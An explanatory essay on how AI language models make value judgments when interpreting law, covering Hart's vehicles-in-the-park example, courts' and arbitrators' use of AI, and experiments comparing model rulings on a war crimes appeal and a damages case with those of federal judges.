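# Value judgments and bias when AI systems interpret the law

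## Where does legal interpretation call for value judgments, and how do AI systems come to make them?

Legal interpretation is determining what a legal text means, usually to apply it to particular facts. Judges, lawyers and officials do it, as does anyone who reads a parking sign, and it usually takes no effort. But in some disputes, competent lawyers who know the facts and the law still disagree about the answer. Legal philosophers call these hard cases. Whoever decides one has to make a value judgment, which is a decision about what is fair, good or important that the legal materials do not settle by themselves.

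Some answers to legal questions now come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT that developers train first to continue text and then to answer requests. An LLM will answer a hard case as readily as an easy one. Its answer may be a suggestion to a judge, a draft opinion or a data point in an experiment. In a broad sense, any such answer to a disputed legal question is a ruling, just as a court's decision is. Rulings show bias when they lean systematically one way relative to a stated baseline.

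### A rule about vehicles in a park

The standard example comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it in a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A town forbids vehicles in its park. A man who drives his car across the lawn has clearly broken the rule. Hart placed cars in the core of the word's settled meaning, and bicycles, roller skates and toy cars in a surrounding "penumbra" of doubtful cases.

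Doubt about a legal text can come from ambiguity, where a word or sentence has two or more distinct meanings. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) gives the example of a notice inviting applications from individuals "with a degree in law and in computing", which could require both degrees or accept either. A careful drafter can fix that with one word. Vagueness is harder to fix, because a vague word has a single meaning with an unclear boundary. Electric scooters, kick-scooters and tricycles are borderline cases of "vehicle", and a drafter who moves the boundary only creates new ones. Even a precise word has what Hart, borrowing from Friedrich Waismann, called open texture, meaning that it may one day have to be applied to a case nobody foresaw, such as a delivery robot under a careful definition of "vehicle" written in 1961.

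A rule can also be hard to apply when its wording is clear. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but few people would fine a driver who crossed the park to reach someone having a heart attack. In 1958, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart with the case of local patriots who want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He argued that a reader cannot tell even whether a case belongs in the core without asking what the rule is for.

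A judge who went by the text alone would keep out both the ambulance and the truck. Asking about the rule's purpose helps only partly. If the council wanted to protect walkers from traffic, a truck that never moves does no harm and can stay. But a speeding ambulance is the kind of danger the council had in mind, and a judge who lets it in has to decide that a life matters more than the aim of the rule. Precedent can leave similar choices. Suppose an earlier court admitted a fire engine, and another upheld a fine against a charity that had parked a food van on the grass. The ambulance is similar enough to the fire engine. The truck is stationary and well meant, like the van, but it is not there to serve customers, and somebody has to decide which similarities count. If the veterans raised the money for the pedestal after a parks official had told them to go ahead, fairness is a separate reason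 to let the truck stay.

Hart concluded that the law does not settle such cases and that judges exercise discretion, choosing somewhat as a legislator would but within narrower limits. Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher of law, attacked this view from 1967 onwards. He argued that law contains principles as well as rules, and that principles weigh for or against a result without dictating it. His best-known illustration was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. In Dworkin's view, the judges found the answer that best fitted the community's past decisions and showed them in their best moral light, rather than inventing new law. He believed that nearly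 every hard case has such an answer. Hart replied, in a postscript published in 1994, after his death, that principles narrow a judge's discretion without abolishing it.

Hart and Dworkin both thought that deciding a hard case requires a value judgment. They disagreed about whether the judge who makes it can be mistaken about the law, and this affects how an AI system can be tested. If Dworkin was right, testers can measure a model against a correct answer, however hard it is to find, whereas if Hart was right, they must choose a baseline, which is itself a value judgment. Janeček and Sartor point out that a question like the park rule has no ground truth, so in practice evaluators use authoritative precedents or how persuasive a human jury finds the argument as their baseline.

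### Rules, standards and schools of reading

Lawmakers can decide how much judgment to leave to others. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves the result to the judgment of the person who applies it. The ban on vehicles is a rule, but the ambulance example shows that a rule can also leave the result unsettled.

Theories of judging differ over what a judge should do then. Formalism means deciding by rules and precedent alone, without regard to sympathy, policy or morality. Realists hold that fairness, policy and personal outlook also influence judges, and some add that they should. The main rival American approaches to reading statutes are textualism and purposivism. Harvard Law School's account of a panel on AI and interpretation describes textualism as giving priority to the "ordinary meaning" of a law when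 it was written. Ordinary meaning is what the text would convey to a typical speaker of the language. A purposivist asks what the lawmakers were trying to achieve and prefers the reading that serves that purpose.

Purposivism and textualism both require value judgments. A purposivist has to choose how broadly to state the purpose of the park rule, which could be to keep walkers safe or to make the park pleasant for everyone, and that choice can decide the case. Textualists defend their method by appealing to predictability and respect for the words the legislature enacted. These are good values, but no statute requires interpreters to put them ahead of mercy, for example toward a child on a bicycle.

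Janeček and Sartor imagine a child, Tom, who wants to ride his bicycle in a park where vehicles are banned. They set out his dispute with the park guardian in the form that researchers use to model legal argument on a computer. The guardian argues from ordinary language that "vehicle" covers anything that carries people, so the ban applies to Tom's bicycle. Tom's side argues from purpose that "vehicle" should exclude children's bicycles, because letting children cycle helps families enjoy the park and hardly disturbs anyone. In the model, each argument holds unless another defeats it, and an argument can attack only arguments that are no stronger than itself. Janeček and Sartor rate the argument from purpose as stronger, so Tom is allowed in. The wording of the ban doesn't supply that rating, and reversing it would make the guardian win even if every other premise stayed the same.

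### How the choice gets into a language model

With older legal software, somebody had to write the choice down. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to the facts a user typed in. One rule might be that vehicles are prohibited in the park. The program could then ask the user whether the thing at hand was a vehicle, which left the interpretation to the user. Or the programmer could add a second rule, that a bicycle is a vehicle, and so decide in advance for everyone. Janeček and Sartor describe this as a transfer of interpretive power from the official to the engineer. The second rule stops Tom even if an official might have let him through, but anyone could read that rule and object to it.

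An LLM contains no such line. Developers build an LLM in stages, starting with pretraining, in which they feed an enormous amount of text to a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. A training algorithm compares this prediction with the fragment that actually follows and adjusts the numbers to make that fragment a little more probable. After a great many repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. If the training text includes statutes, judgments, textbooks and online arguments about cyclists, the network learns how people use "vehicle" and how judges justify their decisions. Janeček and Sartor warn that a model may promote outdated or overruled views simply because they appear so often in the training data.

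After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so it needs post-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, and then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that human raters, or a model imitating them, prefer. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. Each of these steps depends on someone's idea of a good answer. A rater who likes caution in legal advice and a company that wants to avoid lawsuits both influence the model's later answers about Tom's bicycle, even if neither ever thought about rules for parks.

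The last layer comes after training. The company that offers a product usually places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Legal research products also search a database and insert the documents they find into the prompt, so the choice of database and search method affects which authorities the model receives. The model then generates its answer one fragment at a time, based on probabilities and often with some random variation, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

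Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI has since superseded, the park question about children's bikes. The reply began with the purpose of the ban, which it said probably covers bicycles if the aim was to protect pedestrians, but probably not if the aim was to prevent noise and fumes. It then noted that many traffic codes class a bicycle as a vehicle, and that a child's bike is still a bicycle. It ended with two rules of thumb. On the "safe, most defensible" reading, children's bikes are prohibited unless something explicitly allows them. On the reading closest to what the council likely intended, it depends, because many park bans are meant to cover only cars and motorbikes.

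This reads as even-handed advice, and it may be good advice for a parent who wants to avoid a fine. But neither reading is safe for a judge, because one stops Tom from riding and the other exposes walkers to bicycles. Treating the broad reading as more defensible puts the text ahead of the purpose, while Janeček and Sartor's own model of the dispute does the reverse. It also sets a default that the thing is forbidden unless someone has permitted it. The rule of lenity in criminal law sets the opposite default, since it requires courts to resolve doubt about a penal law in favour of the accused. The chatbot's default is a value choice presented as a practical tip, rather than a mistake of law or fact. This single conversation shows that an answer can take a side while saying very little, but it cannot show which way models tend to lean.

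Janeček and Sartor conclude that nobody should treat LLMs as authoritative oracles on interpretation, and they base much of their argument on the models' weak reasoning and lack of understanding. That part of the argument weakens as models improve, but the problem of values remains, because even a system that reasoned flawlessly would have to decide whether a law's text or its purpose takes priority before it could tell Tom anything.

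### Where the answers matter now

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) provide the best figures on judges' use of AI, in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in the courts they covered, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Very few reported using AI for anything closer to the decision itself. Five judges (4.5%) used it to inform decisions and two (1.8%) to make them. Another two used it to draft documents filed in cases.

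These numbers should be read with caution, because fewer than one judge in four answered, only six of those who did were from the courts of appeals, and judges may be reluctant to admit using AI. Fifteen respondents said they did not use AI in their work after reporting, a few questions earlier, that they sometimes did. Research and decision are also harder to separate than the categories suggest. One judge described asking AI broad, open-ended questions to be steered towards "appropriate authority or precedent", but in a hard case much of the dispute is about which precedent is appropriate.

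Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told the Washington Post that he sometimes has an AI tool draft a ruling in an area he knows well, after he has decided the outcome (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). He also gave the example of uploading the whole record of an age discrimination case and asking the tool for statements "that appear discriminatory". This task involves judgment as well as document review, because the tool must apply a standard to decide whether a remark about a colleague's energy or "fit" appears discriminatory. Any remark that the tool passes over may never be reviewed again. Other courts have signed contracts for AI tools. Wu reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a year-long pilot in March 2026 with Learned Hand, a start-up that builds an AI tool for judges. The company also counts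 the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states among its users.

Some judges have publicly acknowledged using LLMs. Avery (2026) recalls in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* that in 2023 Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal put a ChatGPT summary of an area of law into a judgment, having recognised it as what he was about to write himself. In at least two opinions, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom has consulted chatbots about disputed words. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, speak of "simulated judgments" when an LLM helps produce an opinion but the judge remains in control of it and responsible for it.

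So far the scandals have concerned invented facts. In 2025, AI errors got into orders by two federal judges, who blamed a clerk and an intern. One of those cases was a challenge to a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. An appeals court vacated the judge's injunction and reassigned the case in October 2026, as Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. Opposing counsel can catch a nonexistent case by looking it up, but they have no such check for a draft that consistently gives more weight to text than to purpose, or to an employer's reasons than to an employee's. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the same difficulty about a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI, questioning how anyone could detect such reliance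 if there were no glaring errors.

Arbitration, in which the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone furthest towards giving an AI system a formal role. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading provider, launched its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, provided both sides opt in. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties submit their claims and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues. The parties never see the system's analysis or draft, so they cannot tell whether the human arbitrator changed anything.

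The values in those drafts can be traced to human arbitrators. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the developers trained the system on arbitrators' reasoning in the association's past construction cases. Construction contracts contain many standards, such as a duty to finish within a reasonable time. A system trained on this reasoning will tend to repeat the arbitrators' views of what is reasonable, including any habit of favouring contractors or owners.

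The system has had far more publicity than use. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report from May, notes that it had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. The association advertises cost savings of 35–45%, but at that date it had no completed awards to support the figure. It plans to expand, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) mentions consumer and employment law as later targets, where the two sides are seldom equals and more depends on fairness. The same article quotes the law professor David Horton, who says courts may step in if an arbitrator exceeded the powers granted, committed misconduct or showed bias, but generally cannot examine the reasoning behind an award. A doubtful value judgment in an arbitral award is therefore likely to stand.

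AI agents, LLM-based systems that carry out tasks such as sending messages or filing forms, also have to interpret the law to determine what they themselves may do. Janeček and Sartor urge extreme caution here. If a chatbot misreads the park rule, a person can still disregard its answer, but an agent with the power to issue fines would have fined Tom.

Courts have begun to address AI systems directly. On November 30, 2026, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI while they argue before her or during trial. Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026) describes the hearing that led to the order, at which a lawyer read replies to nearly all of her questions off his phone. The order also asks AI agents to warn their users themselves, according to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns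 chatbots* (2026). An agent that tries to comply has to interpret the ban, much as one has to interpret the rule against vehicles in the park. A lawyer reading out a chatbot's reply clearly falls under it, as an ordinary car does under the park rule. A deaf lawyer who follows the judge's questions through AI captioning is closer to the case of the ambulance, and the agent has to decide whether to warn her.

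## Can AI systems model the value judgments of human judges?

An AI system could model a judge by deciding cases as judges do, predicting what judges will decide, or adopting an outlook described to it and ruling accordingly. People often have one of these abilities without the others. A lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for years may predict her rulings well while thinking most of them are wrong. A law teacher can argue for a judicial philosophy in class without ever applying it to a real defendant. Success at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of success at another.

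To test whether an AI system can model the value judgments of human judges, researchers need a record of how judges decided the same case under controlled conditions. Few such records exist, because judges rarely agree to be experimental subjects. Much of the evidence on LLMs comes from Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, who took two experiments done with US federal judges and repeated them with LLMs.

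### A war crimes appeal

In the older experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 federal judges to act as appeal judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They adapted the real case of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army, whom the trial judges had convicted of aiding and abetting crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that Perišić had "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes, or only that he knew of them and that his support substantially helped.

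The judges received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision, and had under an hour to rule. The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges read a precedent holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and half read one holding that it was necessary, which supported reversal. Both precedents were real, and neither was binding. The researchers replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Each judge decided one of the four resulting versions of the case (a 2 × 2 design).

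A formalist would follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45%. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn had expected the precedent to have the stronger effect. The same researchers then gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools, who responded to the precedent and not to the defendant. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) describes the two sets of results as "diametrically opposed".

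Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's leading model when they started. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, with moderate random variation, for 100 rulings in all. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model to read along with everything else, so it worked from its own summaries of them. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

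| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

Nearly all the disagreement between GPT-4o and the judges is in the first row. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was the remorseful Horvat, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges did so four times in ten, a gap of 60 percentage points. In the other three rows the gap is at most 16 points. The first row is also where a judge has to choose between following the precedent and being lenient.

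GPT-4o did not strictly follow precedent either. Given a precedent that supported reversal, it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs. The students followed that precedent more often. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards affirming, because appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review and its training text would reflect that.

The judges upheld Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent was in his favour as when it was against him, which neither formalism nor realism would predict. Posner and Saran think the small sample may be responsible. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each figure in the judges' column is based on a handful of people, and the 60-point gap could easily have been 40 or 75 with another group.

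The evidence that precedent has a weak influence on judges is stronger. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) had 299 judges from seven countries decide an international criminal appeal. The effect of precedent was barely detectable and, by the researchers' estimate, smaller than the effect of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. A review, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2023), notes that few experiments have directly tested the effect of law on judges, and calls the effect they found "puzzlingly weak". So a model that follows precedent consistently probably differs from most judges, at least in the laboratory.

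The judges' rulings varied with the defendant's character, but they explained them in terms of law, much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran counted how often each group's short explanations mentioned precedent, and found it in 99% of GPT-4o's, 61% of the judges' and 63% of the students'. For policy, meaning the effect of the judgment on future behaviour, the figures were 0%, 16% and 63%. Nobody in any group mentioned sympathy. Three judges voted to reverse after writing reasons for upholding, an error that GPT-4o never made. The students reached similar results to GPT-4o, but their interest in policy makes their arguments look quite different, which limits the comparison between the two.

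Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment in 14 further settings, running GPT-4o and six other models at different levels of randomness. In 12 of the 14, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, was also closer to the students, but it resembled both groups less than GPT-4o had in the original runs. It differed from the judges by about 60 points on average and from the students by 33, compared with 21 and 11 for GPT-4o.

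Both exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At one randomness setting, it came within seven points of the judges on average and responded to both precedent and sympathy. At a slightly lower setting, it upheld more often when precedent supported reversal. A model that had learned to weigh sympathy as judges do should not change so much after such a small adjustment, so the close match looks like an accident.

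Some of the newer models did respond to sympathy. Eight of the 14 settings used models that could read the full documents, and four of those eight showed an effect. Llama 4 Scout, from Meta, treated Horvat more leniently than Vuković at both randomness settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated him more harshly at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o had missed the sympathetic details because its summaries left them out. A difference between the models themselves is more likely, because by Posner and Saran's own account those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both word for word.

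### A car accident and a cap on damages

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) used a more routine dispute than a war crimes appeal. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages after a car accident. In the case, Beatrice Parker was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 when the judges took part.

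The accident happens in one of these two states, and both friends live in the other. The driver then moves to Wyoming or South Dakota, where the case is heard. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann read South Dakota's precedents as pointing to the state where both parties lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, using details such as a job as a paramedic or a drug dealer. They found no effect of sympathy this time, and at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that the rule constrained them more than the standard.

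In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, each of the eight versions 25 times. It gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges had given it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer 100% of the time. Telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment made no difference. It could not identify the study from the materials, so it was probably not repeating a published answer.

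The 52% figure is close to chance, but it combines two very different groups of judges. Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer, while only 22 of 48 did under South Dakota's standard. The South Dakota group dominates the average because it is much larger, and the "correct" answer under that standard is open to dispute.

South Dakota follows the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which tells courts to consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. A comment adds that a shared home state is "likely" to be the most significant one. Posner and Saran doubt that this leaves only one permissible answer. They quote a judge who listed the connections with Kansas, including the accident, the rental of the car and all the medical treatment, and called the argument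 from a shared home state "trivial" by comparison. If they are right, that judge was using the discretion that a standard gives. In that case, GPT-5 was applying an open-ended standard as if it were a rule in its 100 runs, rather than avoiding mistakes, on a question that divided the federal judges almost evenly.

Posner and Saran also think some of the judges may have considered it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, and found it easier to act on that view where the law was vague. They present this explanation as plausible but not proven. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, while following the expected answers would have meant applying it in 46%. They fell 17 points short of the expected rate under the standard and 8 points short under the rule, but these differences are not statistically significant. Two judges who departed from Wyoming's rule invoked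 a public policy exception to avoid the cap, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

Simple error also explains a good part of the pattern. What matters is where the parties lived at the time of the accident, but 14 of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota relied on where they lived afterwards. The judges' preferences may have contributed to these mistakes. Nine of the 23 judges for whom the expected answer was the cap made the mistake and awarded full damages, whereas only five of the 25 for whom the expected answer was full damages made it and applied the cap. People tend to check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion, but with numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

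GPT-4o, which took the same test before GPT-5 came out, made the same mistake about dates in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings. In seven of the 21, it also cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason to choose Nebraska law, for example because this would compensate the victim. None of the 17 judges who made the same wrong choice mentioned the cap. If the judges shared that motive, the model wrote down a value judgment that they left unstated. GPT-5 showed no such preference in its rulings or its reasons.

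The other models' scores range from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 50% for both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. None showed an effect of sympathy, though two Llama models avoided the cap somewhat, as the judges did. GPT-4.1's 50% is close to the judges' 52%, but it always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule. It applied the law of the shared home state whatever the court's own law required, while the judges' 52% came from people weighing the same materials differently. A match in overall rates is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured anyone's values, since two decision-makers can depart from the law equally often and have nothing else in common.

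### Telling a model how to judge

An instruction might make a model judge more like human judges than it does by default. Posner and Saran tried several on GPT-4o in the war crimes case. In the most direct one, they told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, since real judges often do, and repeated the reminder at the end of the prompt. The average gap between GPT-4o and the judges shrank from 21 points to 18, the smallest gap under any of their instructions. But GPT-4o still treated Horvat and Vuković alike, and the gap narrowed because it stopped responding to the precedent. Its explanations acknowledged Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it, in one case because it "does not negate his culpability". Two reworded instructions, one about regret instead of sympathy, did no better.

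Posner and Saran next used a teaching text, Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949). In it, starving explorers trapped in a cave throw dice to choose one of their group, then kill and eat him. The survivors are rescued and tried for murder, and five fictional judges write conflicting opinions, each based on a different view of what law is. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the article and had it predict how each judge would rule on Horvat's appeal when the precedent supported his conviction. It predicted that Truepenny and Keen, who keep to the legal text, would uphold the conviction, and that Foster, who appeals to natural law, and Handy, who appeals to practical consequences and common sense, would reverse it. It predicted that Tatting, who is torn, would reach no decision. Posner and Saran found some of GPT-4o's labels for the five philosophies questionable but its predictions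 reasonable.

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o to decide the appeal using each of the five philosophies. It upheld the conviction every time. When told to be a realist, it discussed the social and political consequences of the decision and concluded that requiring specific direction would make it too hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance. Posner and Saran comment that GPT-4o seems to treat a realist as someone who explains why the law is good.

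That criticism is a little unfair for realism. A realist judge could well think that deterring generals matters more than rewarding one general's remorse, and uphold the conviction for the same reasons GPT-4o gave. The results for natural law and pragmatism support the criticism better. GPT-4o had predicted that judges with those outlooks would free Horvat, but it upheld his conviction when told to adopt them itself.

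The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one instruction, when Posner and Saran asked it to imagine that it was a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been correct. Precedent had a stronger effect than in the original experiment, and sympathy had a statistically significant effect. They conclude that GPT-4o acted more like a human judge when it was not asked to play a judge. By their own account, however, the sympathy effect was the reverse of the one seen in judges. GPT-4o approved Horvat's conviction more often than Vuković's, while the judges had been more lenient to Horvat. The average distance from the judges also stayed about the same, at 22 points, so the instruction did not reproduce the judges' values. A final version asked GPT-4o to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment, which made no important difference.

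Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found models much easier to sway. They gave ChatGPT and Claude the questions from two recent Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions, and varied the interpretive method that the models were to use. They report that models' answers to constitutional questions are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments. These results are compatible with Horvat's. Constitutional scholars have argued for decades about what each method implies for abortion, so a model told to use one can draw on many existing arguments. There is no comparable literature on what natural law implies for specific direction, and in Horvat's case the trial judgment, the precedent and the general habit of affirming all favored the same outcome.

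Posner and Saran tested these instructions only on GPT-4o, one of the older models in their study, and some newer models responded to sympathy without being told to. Six or so prompts failed on GPT-4o, but others might work. Still, the results show that a judge who types "decide this as a pragmatist would" may get a formalist ruling in a pragmatist's vocabulary, and would have trouble recognizing this from the text.

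### Predicting a judge's vote

A model can predict how judges' values affect their decisions without sharing those values. Posner and Saran also tested this by asking GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction in each version of the war crimes case. It answered 18 in three versions and 17 in the fourth. These answers are close to the judges' overall rate, but they don't reflect the variation between versions. GPT-4o predicted that about 70% of judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, but 40% did.

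Researchers have had more success with judges they could study individually. For *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on the written opinions of each of the nine justices who sat on the US Supreme Court around 2015. Given the topic of a case, each copy wrote an opinion and cast a vote, and the majority decided. The system matched the real Court in 60% of 96 cases it had not seen. Accuracy for individual justices ranged from 50% for Antonin Scalia to 65% for Samuel Alito. Hamilton compares these results with the roughly 70% accuracy of the best statistical models.

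The copies regularly invented the precedents they cited. Since they still did better than chance, Hamilton suggests that the Court's decisions may not always rest on coherent legal reasons. The result is weak evidence for this. On 96 cases, 60% accuracy is only just distinguishable from chance, and a predictor can succeed for reasons unrelated to the causes of what it predicts, just as a forecaster can predict rain knowing only that the barometer is falling.

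In October 2026, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test, LePhilBench, built from 220 Supreme Court opinions. They come from 110 cases decided between 2005 and 2025, each with exactly one opinion for the Court and one dissent. A law professor helped to design fourteen questions about the outlook that an opinion expresses, such as whether it favours the text or the purpose of a law, strict rules or practical consequences, formal equality or the correction of disadvantage, and limited or active government. For each question, the reader chooses one side or answers that it is hard to say.

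Three annotators with legal training answered all fourteen questions for every opinion. Any two of them gave the same answer 69% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.474, which is usually called moderate agreement (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Ten recent models did the same task and agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

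Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that leading models can understand legal philosophy as trained humans do. The result is impressive as reading, but the human standard is not very high, and it is lowest on the questions most directly about values. Annotators agreed more than 76% of the time on textualism against purposivism and on rules against consequences. They agreed only 51% of the time on the two kinds of equality and 53% on conservative against liberal views of government. A model that matches an average annotator on those last two questions therefore matches someone with whom another annotator disagrees about half the time. Models had trouble with the same questions, so both people and models can identify a judge's method more reliably than the judge's ideas about equality or the role of the state.

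In the second task, each model had to predict how a justice had answered a yes-or-no legal question, given the facts of the case and a profile of the justice. The profile had a number between −1 and +1 for each of the fourteen questions, which was the average of the model's own readings of the justice's earlier opinions. The model was not told the justice's name or whether the justice had been in the majority.

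Every case appeared twice, once for a justice on the Court's side and once for a dissenter, and the two correct answers were opposites. Without a profile, a model received identical text both times, so any consistent answer was right once and wrong once, for an accuracy of 50%. With a profile, accuracy averaged 61.74%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 71%, and the weakest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 52%.

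The models' accuracy was much lower for dissenters than the average. With profiles, they were right for 83% of the justices who had sided with the Court but only 41% of the dissenters, which is worse than chance. That was still much better than the 9% they scored for dissenters without profiles, when they backed the Court's answer about 91% of the time.

The 91% figure is suspiciously high, since always giving the more common of the two answers would have matched the Court in only 57% of cases. Either the models are extraordinarily good at working out the law from a short summary of the facts, even in cases that divided the justices, or they recalled the outcomes. Zheng and colleagues accept the second explanation, writing that the models "mostly recall" the Court's judgment.

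They nevertheless attribute the improvement to reasoning from the profile, and they have a good argument. If the fourteen numbers had only disrupted the models' memory, some answers would have flipped at random and accuracy would have stayed at 50%. But accuracy rose for all ten models, so the profile must have contained usable information about how a particular justice would vote.

How the models used this information is less clear. A model that has memorized a case may also have memorized who dissented. A fourteen-number profile of a committed originalist who favors limited government fits only a few of the eleven justices tested, so a model could infer roughly whose profile it was and recall the vote. It could also recall only that the liberal justices had lost, and check whether the profile looked liberal. In either case, the model would not be applying a philosophy to the facts. When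 Zheng and colleagues removed the question about conservative and liberal views, most of the improvement remained (about 10 points, compared with 12). But other dimensions, such as originalism, tend to divide the justices along the same lines. Thirteen of the fourteen dimensions improved accuracy even when supplied alone, as one would expect if many of them carried the same political signal.

The models' score of 41% on dissents counts against the strongest version of this suspicion, because a model that could both identify the justice and remember the vote would score far higher. Perhaps the models did some real reasoning with some help from memory. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate and propose testing models on unfamiliar cases and invented profiles. Litigants only need to predict votes in new cases, and until someone runs those tests, the results do not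 show how well a model would do that.

### Does formalism make a better judge?

These experiments mostly found models to be more formalist than judges, and the most accurate models in the car accident case were the most formalist of all. Posner and Saran's readers drew opposite conclusions from this. Many took it to show that the model was the better judge. Posner and Saran disagree, and their main argument is the resemblance to students. If GPT-4o judged better than the federal judges, then so did the law students, and few people would accept that. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a lecture in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

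Most people would say no, but their reasons may have little to do with this appeal. A student cannot run a trial or assess a frightened witness, and has not earned anyone's trust. The dispute is over whether students answer a narrow legal question worse than judges do when they have all the materials in front of them. The argument works only for someone who already believes that experience on the bench improves judges' values rather than just making judges more confident in acting on them.

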